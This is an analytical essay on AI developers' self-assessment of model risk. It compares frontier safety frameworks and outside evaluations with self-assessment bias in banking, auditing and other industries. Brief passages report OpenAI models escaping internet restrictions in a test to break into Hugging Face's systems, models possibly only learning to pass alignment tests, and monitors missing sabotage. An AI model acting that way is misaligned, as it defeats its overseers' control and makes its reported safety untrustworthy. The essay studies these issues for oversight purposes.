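METR reviewed this argument separately in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

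Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect it if the risk were higher. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

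In February, METR had similarly accepted the rating for automated research but not the argument for it. That distinction matters more this time because the rating depends on the limits of models that Anthropic is improving about twice as fast as before.

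## Risk determinations at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI developers

Anthropic's competitors also decide for themselves whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

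These frameworks leave developers a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would get 54%. Low scores are unsurprising in such a young field, but many commitments were also so vague that outsiders could hardly tell whether a company had kept them.

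### Who decides, and what they publish

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI may not release it until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, but it can't stop a release by itself because the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

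At Google, the "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but does not identify this body or its members. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the framework whether the people who approve a release are also responsible for getting it out on time.

Developers also differ in how much of their evidence they publish. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and gives the company's methods and results for each. Meta published much less about Llama 4 in 2025. It reported that it had tested whether the model could automate cyberattacks and exploit security flaws, but gave no numerical results, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Readers therefore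 can't tell whether the model failed every test or passed most of them. The same comparison describes another developer's tests in more detail, listing 100 hacking challenges at three levels of difficulty and two simulated attacks on a realistic network.

### Google's thresholds

Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. Each describes the minimum capabilities at which a model without safeguards would pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for some risks.

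| Risk | Critical level | Tracked level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps them enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm |
| Cyberattacks | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Harmful manipulation | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | None |
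| Faster AI research | Has helped make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control |
| Automated AI research | Can fully automate the work of "any team" at Google that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Same as above |

None of these levels contains a number. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires progress to double, while Google's requires it to accelerate "substantially", so a 1.5-fold acceleration would fall below Anthropic's threshold but might meet Google's. "Any team" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that a model must be able to replace every such team or just one. Under either reading, a model that could do all the work at three times the cost would not meet the level.

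To find out whether a model has reached a critical level, Google follows roughly these steps:

1. It tests a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. It may skip this for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers.
2. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is noticeably more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.
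3. It compares the model with an alert threshold, set slightly below the critical level so that the company has some warning before a model gets there.
4. If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and plans a response.
5. If a model reaches the critical level, Google prepares a safety case, an argument that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable. The governance function reviews this before release.

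Google automatically counts a model as an acceptable risk if it reaches neither a tracked nor a critical level. A finding that a model has reached neither level therefore saves Google the most work, and that finding depends on Google's own tests and judgment. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Google can also change the alert threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google thinks a model would need to solve about 80 of 100 hacking tasks to be critically dangerous, and sets the alert at 60. A new model solves 65. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level, it may raise the alert threshold, say to 75. This is reasonable if the tasks turned out to be easier than real attacks. But if the next model solves 74, it will not set off an alert, even though it is closer to the critical level than the model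 that solved 65. The framework also allows Google to lower the threshold, for example if models are improving so fast that the old margin no longer gives enough warning.

### Risk compared with other companies' models

When a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google may consider which other models are already publicly available. If a competitor's model is equally capable and has weak safeguards, releasing Google's may add little danger.

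Developers can each estimate their own contribution to a risk accurately while the total risk stays high. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1% without AI, 5% after one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, and 5.5% after a second developer does the same. The second developer has added only half a percentage point, and might call that acceptable. If either developer strengthened its safeguards alone, it would remove only half a point, but if both did, they could remove up to 4.5 points.

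Google says some safeguards lose much of their value unless the whole industry adopts them. But this reasoning gives a developer a way to justify weaker safeguards by pointing to its competitors, whereas a bank cannot lower its capital requirement by pointing out that a competitor makes riskier loans.

### Recent findings that models fell short

Google has also taken precautions before a model reached a critical level. Gemini 3 Pro and its more capable successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google decided that neither had reached the critical level but continued to apply safeguards against this risk, according to a passage from the model card reproduced by ConductAtlas.

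Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the research with people still involved. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting service, the model card lists both critical levels for AI research as not reached.

Google reached this conclusion weeks before METR judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. Both findings could be right. Anthropic may be getting more out of AI in its research, and METR's estimate of the acceleration was lower when it included other developers' models. Google may also have measured acceleration differently, and Cotra's figures for Anthropic ranged from two to ten times depending on the measure.

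Self-serving bias could produce the same finding, and outsiders have little way to test for it. For these levels, Google may use information about the speed of its own research, which others mostly don't have. This is sensible, because nobody is likely to try harder than Google to speed up Google's research, but it makes the result harder to check than a test others could run. The report on Gemini 4 Argon has a separate section on independent outside testing for each of the three misuse risks, but no such section in its assessment of automated research.

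FutureSearch estimates about a 31% chance that Google will report crossing an alert threshold for AI research before the end of 2027. That figure depends on how fast the models improve, but also on how Google interprets its thresholds and whether it publishes the result.

Google's framework provides for only limited disclosure when a model reaches a critical level. If Google judges that a model has reached that level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it aims to share relevant information with governments. A model that Google considers adequately safeguarded would not meet that condition, even if it had reached a critical level. In practice Google publishes much more, including a report of more than 90 pages on Gemini 4 Argon.

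### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free without publishing a model card, the document in which developers usually report their safety tests. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

Google's head of product for Gemini explained to the news site TechCrunch on 3 April that the release was "experimental", according to a timeline in *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, a group campaigning for a pause in AI development. Google then published a short model card, which an AI governance expert called meagre. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available.

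Google eventually reported that the model had not reached any critical level, so by its own account the delay had not hidden a dangerous result. Late publication also does not show that Google tested the model late. But the public used the model for weeks before it could see the evidence. A developer that finishes its report after release also has more to lose from an unfavourable finding, because it might have to withdraw a product that people already rely on.

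OpenAI relied on a similar distinction when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because, Fortune reported, the model was "not a frontier model". That description may have been fair, but in both cases the developer's own label for a model determined whether it published a safety report at release. Google's current framework requires an assessment before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, so calling a widely available model experimental would not exempt it from testing. But the framework does not require Google to publish the results by the time of that release.

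### Did developers weaken their commitments?

Citing a new outside review, the American radio programme Here & Now reported in July 2026 that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols (*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*). The review may have been the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, published the same week. According to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), seven independent experts in AI and governance graded nine companies for the index, which found that companies had reversed bans on military use and abandoned other red lines. Anthropic ranked first overall and led five of the six areas graded.

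Expert grades depend on what the experts think makes a good policy. A reversed ban is firmer evidence because anyone can compare the old and new wording. Neither shows whether a company's risk determinations were accurate. A company with weaker commitments may even have less reason to underestimate a risk, since it would have to do less in response to a high estimate.

Some changes have gone in the other direction. In April 2026 Google added its tracked levels and recommended stronger protection against theft for models that reach its critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It also replaced an exploratory approach to misalignment with a defined process for deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

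### The terms on which outsiders test models

Developers usually decide whether to involve an outside reviewer. In its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a process in which a developer's own teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards. Outsiders can support either stage "where appropriate".

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. Developers did 68% of them themselves. Among the rest, the same few outside groups appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. Most of the identifiable funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose, so there may be other financial ties.

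In Gujarat, auditors reported pollution much more accurately when the factories they audited no longer chose and paid them. Foundation funding would remove only part of the pressure on an AI reviewer to please the developer, because the reviewer would still need the developer's permission to examine the next model.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside reviewers often have limited model access, information and time. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it, which leaves room for dispute over how much access is enough.

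The type of access matters as well as the amount. Most external reviewers have tested models from outside the company, shortly before release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Such tests would reveal little about how a developer uses models internally. During one of OpenAI's own tests, for example, its models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an embedded assessment, reviewers usually work in the developer's offices with access to staff, documents and internal systems. METR carried out the first one in March 2026.

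OpenAI published recommendations for outside testing in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). It notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, asking them questions as a user might. Such a test could seriously underestimate a model that can work with software tools for hours. The advice is useful, but it comes from a company whose models outside evaluators will test.

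If developers veto some critical reviews, the published reviews will together give too favourable a picture, even if each one is honest. The same thing happened when failed antidepressant trials were not published in journals. Anthropic had a veto over one of METR's reviews in 2026 and did not use it, but the public cannot tell how many reviews have been vetoed if nobody discloses the vetoes.

These terms may change. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside reviewers, but that doubts remain about the science and the reviewers' independence. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed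 one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

### What happens after outsiders find a problem

Outside testing makes models safer only if somebody acts on the findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, Belfer Center, 2026) looks for public evidence that anyone does. It identifies 1,120 separate findings in 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

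Of these, 211 were unfavourable test results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers found that 179 findings met the criteria they had set in advance for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the developer.

To count as a response, a company's action had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to document the measure publicly and explicitly link it to the outside finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem, or announced the fix without mentioning who had found it, would count as not having responded.

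The 14% of findings with a documented response therefore depends on both how often companies fix problems and how often they publicly credit the outside finding when they do. The figure would be 14% if companies fixed 56% of the problems and gave credit for a quarter of the fixes, or if they fixed only 14% and gave credit every time. The study cannot distinguish between these cases.

Companies sometimes have good reasons not to describe a fix. The details might help people get around a new safeguard, or the company might already have been working on the problem when the report came out. Companies may also fix some problems before release, after a private warning that is never published. But a company usually benefits from announcing that it has made a product safer, so silence in such a large share of cases is some evidence that many findings led to little action.

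Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes, based on those for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. If companies had to answer each significant finding, even privately to a regulator, regulators could tell how much of the 86% is inaction and how much is action that companies didn't disclose.

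## When self-assessment was biased and what reduced the bias

The table compares the eight cases from older industries. Where a case covers several studies, the table gives the best-measured results.

| Case | Who judged | What a high estimate would have cost | How soon errors showed | Who checked | Gap | What narrowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-risk models | Bank | More capital | Years | Supervisor | Default estimates 22–29% lower for the same company when they set capital | Smaller at well-capitalised banks; a later inspection raised risk-weighted assets by 12% |
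| Trading losses | Bank | More capital | Days to months | Supervisor, by counting exceedances | 19–79% too high at Canadian banks; perhaps 20% too low where equity had fallen | Ample capital |
| Company accounts | Managers | Smaller bonus, lower share price | A year or more | Auditor paid by the company | Only 32.4% of companies with proven weak controls had reported them | The shortage of small reported losses vanished after the 2002 reforms |
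| Drug trials | Drug's maker | Lost sales | Years | FDA, medical journals | Antidepressants' effect 32% too large in journals | Advance registration, along with changing attitudes |
| Pollution | Plant or carmaker | Cleaner equipment, penalties | Only when outsiders measured | Regulator | Chinese plants under the strictest limit reported a 40% cut, but satellites showed none | Smaller where the limit was easier to meet |
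| Paid auditors and rating agencies | Reviewer hired by the firm | Lost clients | Weeks on a recheck, years for a rating | Regulator, rarely | 29 in 100 pollution readings falsely within the limit | Assigned auditors, pooled fees and rechecks cut this by about 80% |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Manufacturer's staff | Up to nearly $400 million on one contract | 19 months | FAA | A failure rated below catastrophic contributed to two fatal crashes | A 2020 law, with no measured effect |
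| Hamaoka nuclear plant | Operator | A longer shutdown, at ¥240 billion a year | Possibly never | Nuclear regulator | Probably too low, by an unknown amount | A tip exposed it |

Most of these gaps favoured the firm, but we can't tell why from the table alone. In nearly every row, a high estimate was costly to the firm, the harm fell mainly on other people, and the checker knew less than the firm did. To separate the effects of these conditions, researchers have to compare firms, loans or auditors within the same case.

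### Six conditions that go with bias

| Condition | Best evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The checker depends on the firm | Gujarat's reformed audits | Experiment |
| Candour has a large, immediate cost | German loans to the same company under two capital rules | Natural experiment |
| The firm is under financial strain | Lower risk estimates at banks short of capital | Repeated correlations |
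| The firm is free to choose data and methods | Softer trading-risk models at weaker banks | Correlation |
| Feedback is slow or absent | Loan estimates compared with trading estimates | Comparison of cases |
| Harm falls on others | A model of bank lending | Theory and single cases |

The evidence on dependent checkers is strongest because Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned plants to the reformed system. They also cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

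A checker may be lenient even if it receives no fee. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* studies a 2011 exercise in which European authorities told banks to raise their capital ratios. Banks substantially inflated their reported capital by changing the adjustments that the rules allow, but their owners' funds did not rise to match and their risk did not fall. This happened much more in some countries than in others, which suggests that some national authorities let their banks do it.

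The German comparison by Behn and colleagues is convincing evidence that firms' self-assessments are biased when candour would hurt them, because both banks were estimating the same thing. The gap at Chinese power plants also supports this, since it appeared mainly where compliance was hardest.

Financial strain is not random, and a badly run bank may have both little capital and poor models. Plosser and Santos partly deal with this by showing that the link holds within individual banks over time. Begley and colleagues found a similar link for trading losses, but outside the financial crisis it was too weak to distinguish from zero.

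A firm under strain can use its discretion to report less risk, and the banks studied by Merrouche and colleagues seem to have done so. Begley and colleagues found that a bank's value-at-risk, which should rise after the stock market has been volatile, rose less when the bank's equity was low. The banks may have chosen volatility figures that made their risk look lower.

An experiment also suggests that complicated material leaves more room for bias. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), people negotiated in a simulated labour dispute. Their views of a fair outcome favoured their own side, and this bias grew when they had more background information. Similarly, capital requirements in Germany differed more from actual loan losses where banks had more inputs to estimate, though this difference was mostly not statistically significant in stricter tests.

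Banks learn their trading results every evening and have often overstated their trading risk, but they understated the risk of loan defaults, which take years to count. This fits the idea that quick feedback discourages bias, though the two kinds of estimate differ in other ways too. Quick feedback is also of little use if the firm controls it. Chinese power plants posted emissions readings every hour, but the gap between those readings and actual emissions emerged only from satellite data.

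Harm to others has the least direct evidence because it is present in almost every case, which leaves few cases without it for comparison. Leitner and Yilmaz use a model to show why it might matter. They compare two banks with the same assets, one owing $1 and the other 80 cents. The owners of the less indebted bank bear more of any loss. If the regulator sees everything the banks learn, the more indebted bank runs only a crude analysis of a risky project, while the other runs a detailed one. A firm that bears more of the harm therefore has more reason to find out the truth.

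These conditions seem to make self-serving bias more likely but not inevitable. Pérignon and colleagues found that Canadian banks overstated their trading risk. Among German banks with internal models, the larger ones reported slightly higher default risks. Chinese plants in the strictest regions often admitted breaking the new limit, and drug trials on the public American registry show no suspicious cluster of barely significant results.

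### Bias without intent

Firms' records rarely show what their staff believed, but researchers can study beliefs in a laboratory. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Each pair had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and both sides paid legal fees for every five minutes of delay. Before negotiating, each person guessed how much a real judge had awarded. The award was $30,560, and anyone who guessed within $5,000 of it earned a small bonus.

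The main comparison was between people who learned their side before reading the testimony and people who learned it only after making their guess (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Pairs who knew their sides from the start settled less often. Both groups had the same reasons to bluff while bargaining, so the difference must have come from how they read the evidence.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers. The effect was in the same direction but much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis favoured there being no effect. They still considered the replication successful because people who knew their side gave more weight to the legal arguments that supported it, which accounted for the fall in settlements. The original study probably overestimated the effect.

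In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) first gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five accounting problems without clear answers. Auditors who imagined that the company under review had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors' own valuations also favoured the company more when it was their client, but that difference was not statistically significant.

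In a second experiment, 112 people recruited around two universities played buyers, sellers or their advisers in the sale of a fictional company. Everyone received the same information. After advising their clients, the advisers privately gave the experimenter a valuation that was supposed to be impartial. They earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of eight professors.

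On average, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers valued it at $9.8 million. When asked how much their role had influenced their valuations, the sellers' advisers said it had added about $0.9 million, and the buyers' advisers said it had taken off about $0.1 million. Together, the two groups acknowledged only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

Paying advisers according to their client's success made no significant difference to these private valuations. Advisers on a fixed fee were also biased, although they gained nothing by favouring the client. In a third experiment, where every adviser had a fixed fee, the gap was $5.2 million. Of those advisers, 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were right. A salaried engineer or risk modeller may likewise lean towards a low estimate because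 the employer wants one, even if they gain nothing directly from it.

The advisers had little at stake and faced no punishment for fraud. They may also have wanted their private valuation to match what they had just told their client. Larger rewards don't seem to solve the problem. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, assigned people to act as prosecutors or defence lawyers and then asked them to predict the court's ruling. Their predictions still favoured their assigned side after they had stopped playing the role, even when they were offered a substantial payment for accuracy. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

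A firm can therefore produce a biased estimate without anyone intending to, but some cases in the table involved deliberate deception. Volkswagen and Chubu Electric concealed what they were doing, and auditors in Gujarat apparently invented readings.

Duflo and colleagues treat their experiment partly as a test of an earlier claim by Bazerman and others that auditors deeply involved with their clients cannot be impartial. The same audit firms reported more honestly at plants in the reformed system, so they could evidently do better when their incentives changed. But the reform also assigned auditors at random, which loosened their ties to the plants, so the result doesn't refute the claim.

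### Why penalties do little about sincere bias

A penalty for lying deters only people who know they are lying. In the reporting model from the first section, a firm with k = 1 and L = 4 understates its own estimate of the risk by 0.25. Suppose the true risk is 10, but the firm's staff sincerely estimate 9.7. The firm then reports 9.45. If the regulator makes the penalty ten times as heavy, the firm reports 9.675. The deliberate error falls from 0.25 to 0.025, but the sincere error stays at 0.3.

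The advisers in the company-sale experiment stayed biased even though they had a financial reason to be accurate. Penalising every gap, honest or not, would give a firm a reason to look for its own mistakes, but it may not remove the bias either. Moore and colleagues add that a client's wishes are immediate and certain, while legal punishment is distant and unlikely.

Having people list the weaknesses in their own case worked better in the lawsuit experiment. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had some participants do this before guessing the judge's award. Without the list, plaintiffs guessed $21,800 more than defendants on average. With it, the difference was $4,700, small enough to be due to chance. The share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

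Telling people about the bias had no effect in the researchers' earlier work. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. An exercise like this would cost a firm almost nothing, but the evidence for it comes from only 49 pairs of business students. A firm that deliberately understates a risk could also list only harmless items.

### Comparing the remedies

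| Remedy | Best evidence that it works | Effect on sincere bias |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned checkers | Experiment, but as part of a package | Corrects it if the checkers have no stake and can gather their own evidence |
| Independent measurement | Part of the same experiment; many comparisons that exposed gaps | Corrects it where the risk can be measured |
| Compulsory disclosure | Before-and-after comparisons | Helps if outsiders can redo the analysis |
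| Preset penalties | Correlations from banks' trading estimates | Little |
| Floors under the estimate | Mostly theory and calculation | Limits the damage without correcting the estimate |

Assigned checkers and independent measurement have the best support, but the Gujarat experiment tested them together with a higher fee. Remedies may also depend on each other. Duflo and colleagues cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

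The main advantage of independent measurement over penalties is that it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. But it exposed Volkswagen only after researchers stopped using the official test. Rare disasters such as major earthquakes can't be measured before they happen, so a checker can examine only the data and reasoning behind the estimate.

The best evidence for compulsory disclosure comes from the advance registration of drug trials, although attitudes were changing at the same time. Registration works because the firm must commit to a plan before it knows the results, and others can then compare the results with the plan.

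Disclosing a conflict of interest may make bias worse. In an abstract reproduced by Decision Science News, Cain, Moore and Loewenstein warn that advisers may feel that admitting a conflict entitles them to give more biased advice.

Preset penalties may have helped make banks cautious about trading losses in calm years, but they worked worst when capital was scarce. Begley and colleagues explain that a bank that underreports its risk saves capital now and faces the penalty later, when capital may be cheaper. Suppose a bank would pay 15 cents to avoid holding an extra dollar of capital for a year during a crisis, but only 5 cents in a normal year. If it holds one dollar less for a year during the crisis and must hold two dollars more in a later normal year, it gains 15 cents and loses 10, even though the penalty is twice the capital it saved. Sizova models a regulator who chooses the capital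 requirement and the penalty together to make honest reporting worthwhile.

A floor does not require the regulator to detect anything. Leitner and Yilmaz cite work by Blum showing that a minimum leverage ratio can help when a regulator has little power to audit or punish, though Colliard's model shows that it can backfire. Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would work better than further refining model-based regulation. But simpler rules would lose some of the accuracy that led regulators to use firms' estimates.

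### Why the cases cannot give a base rate

The table does not show that most self-assessment is biased. Investigators examined Boeing, Volkswagen and Vioxx because something had gone wrong, and research on bank models grew after the 2008 crisis. Even the Gujarat experiment took place where people expected trouble, since Duflo and colleagues report that the regulator, auditors and plants all agreed beforehand that the audits were unreliable.

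Biased self-assessment can look more common than it is if scandals lead researchers to study the biased schemes more often. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 self-assessment schemes are badly biased, and that researchers study 30% of the biased schemes, because of scandals, and 1% of the others. They will study 30 biased schemes and nine sound ones, so 77% of the schemes they study will be biased, compared with 10% of all schemes. Journals may widen this gap if they prefer striking results.

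Some of the studies avoid this problem within their own industry. The German researchers did not single out failed banks, and the Gujarat experiment covered every eligible plant in two regions. Their results are good estimates for those banks and plants, but they can't show how often firms misjudge their risks in industries that nobody has had a reason to investigate.

The evidence on conditions and remedies is less vulnerable to selection bias because it comes mostly from comparisons within an industry. Even if researchers study only troubled industries, a comparison between strong and weak banks can still be valid. But the size of an effect may not carry over to other industries. A reform that removes 80% of false reports in an industry where auditors often invented their readings would have far fewer to remove in one where most auditors were already honest.

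## How far AI developers meet these conditions

AI developers have many of the same reasons to underestimate risk as the firms in the older cases. A high estimate can delay a valuable product, outside reviewers need the developer's permission to check the estimate, and other people could suffer most of the harm if it is wrong. But AI developers warn the public about their own technology, and some of their staff resign and testify against them, which rarely happened in the older cases.

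### What a high estimate costs

If a developer finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it may have to add safeguards or postpone the release. Anthropic's revenue reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). If a new model would raise that revenue by 10%, postponing it for a month would cost about $380 million in revenue, nearly as much as Boeing could have lost under its contract with Southwest Airlines. The company might recover some of this later, but it might lose customers to a competitor that didn't wait.

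Competition seems to put AI developers that wait at a disadvantage. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for slower AI development (Huo, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, backed Amodei's call (Ingham, *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race*, 2026). A company that could slow down alone without much disadvantage would have less need for its competitors to slow down too.

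Developers also depend on investors, because their revenue isn't keeping pace with their spending, as Primack (2026) notes in *Anthropic files for its IPO*. Anthropic listed its shares in November and raised a record $93.5 billion, and OpenAI may follow next year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Anthropic only partly resembles a bank short of capital, since it has just raised plenty. But investors valued it at about 40 times its sales over the past year. They must expect very fast growth, so news of a long delay could hurt the share price.

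Going public also gives a company a reason to be candid, because investors can sue if it hides an important risk. Anthropic's prospectus warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Tangermann, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, 2026) and warned of liabilities that insurance may not cover (Franzen, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026). Such warnings help protect the company in court, so they are weak evidence of how candid it would be without the threat of lawsuits.

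### Who would bear the harm

California law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Most of the victims would probably have no connection to the developer. A developer's owners can lose no more than the company is worth. Anthropic was worth about $1.2 trillion in November, so its owners have far more to lose than the owners of a nearly insolvent bank. The company could probably pay for a $10 billion disaster if a court held it responsible, but its owners would bear at most a tenth of the cost of a $12 trillion one.

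AI executives could also die in the worst disasters, a danger bankers don't face when they underestimate a borrower's risk of default. This gives the executives a strong personal reason to want accurate risk estimates, but only for disasters that would affect everyone. A cyberattack on a hospital system or a biological attack on one city would probably leave them unharmed.

Even when AI developers share the danger, their interests differ from other people's. An executive might accept a 1% risk of dying in exchange for great wealth and influence, and so impose the same risk on billions of people who would gain much less. An executive who expects a competitor to build the same system anyway may think stopping would achieve little.

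### Claims that nobody can yet check

Developers have no record of AI catastrophes to test their risk estimates against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to cleanly verify or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies report how models score on tests of the models' aims, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. AI that improves itself could also change the risk within months, so even a careful estimate might soon be out of date.

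A company's claim that a risk is "low" is hard to prove false. A claim that its monitoring catches at least 95% of sabotage attempts would be easier to test. Outsiders could stage 200 attempts and count how many the monitoring missed. If it missed 30, rather than the 10 or so the claim allows, the claim would almost certainly be wrong. However, real attempts might not resemble the staged ones.

Smaller failures provide some feedback. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports testimony that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave to the New York City Council in October. He said that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in 2026, they had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", and the company took days to find out. Kokotajlo also testified that AI companies are unusually likely to believe they have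 solved a problem when they haven't, partly because they train their systems rather than design them. That error would be sincere, so penalties for lying would do little to prevent it.

Cotra wants outside investigators to focus on producing new evidence about the risk rather than verifying the companies' current claims, and to publish as much of that evidence as possible. Other scientists could then check the investigators' reasoning, and a company would gain less by choosing a friendly reviewer. Cotra works at METR, which would probably do some of this work, but publishing the evidence would expose METR's own mistakes. The main obstacle is confidentiality, because the most informative evidence may be what a company is least willing to publish, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic shows.

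### Thresholds that the firm can rewrite

An AI developer, unlike a bank, can change the rule as well as its risk estimate. Suppose its policy requires expensive safeguards for any model that scores 60 or higher on some scale of danger, and a new model scores 70. The company could avoid the requirement by falsely reporting a score of 59. It could also keep the estimate accurate and either raise the threshold to 80 or change the policy to say that it "should" add the safeguards instead of "must".

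Most of these policies began as voluntary commitments, so a company could also have avoided the burden from the start by promising less. This is a good reason to expect AI developers to estimate risk more honestly than banks do. It also means an accurate estimate may do little to protect the public if the company has promised to do little in response.

### Public warnings and resignations

AI developers' calls for slower development don't fit the view that the industry hides its dangers, but sceptics think the companies benefit from making them. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that developers seem to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own regulation (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). The developers also needed new investment at the time. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for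 several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

The pause is better evidence of sincerity than the speeches, because it delays OpenAI's own products. Cotra also notes that both companies reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. But a general warning harms a developer much less than a finding that its own model is too dangerous to release. A company could sincerely believe that the industry is heading for disaster and still be too optimistic about the model it is about to launch.

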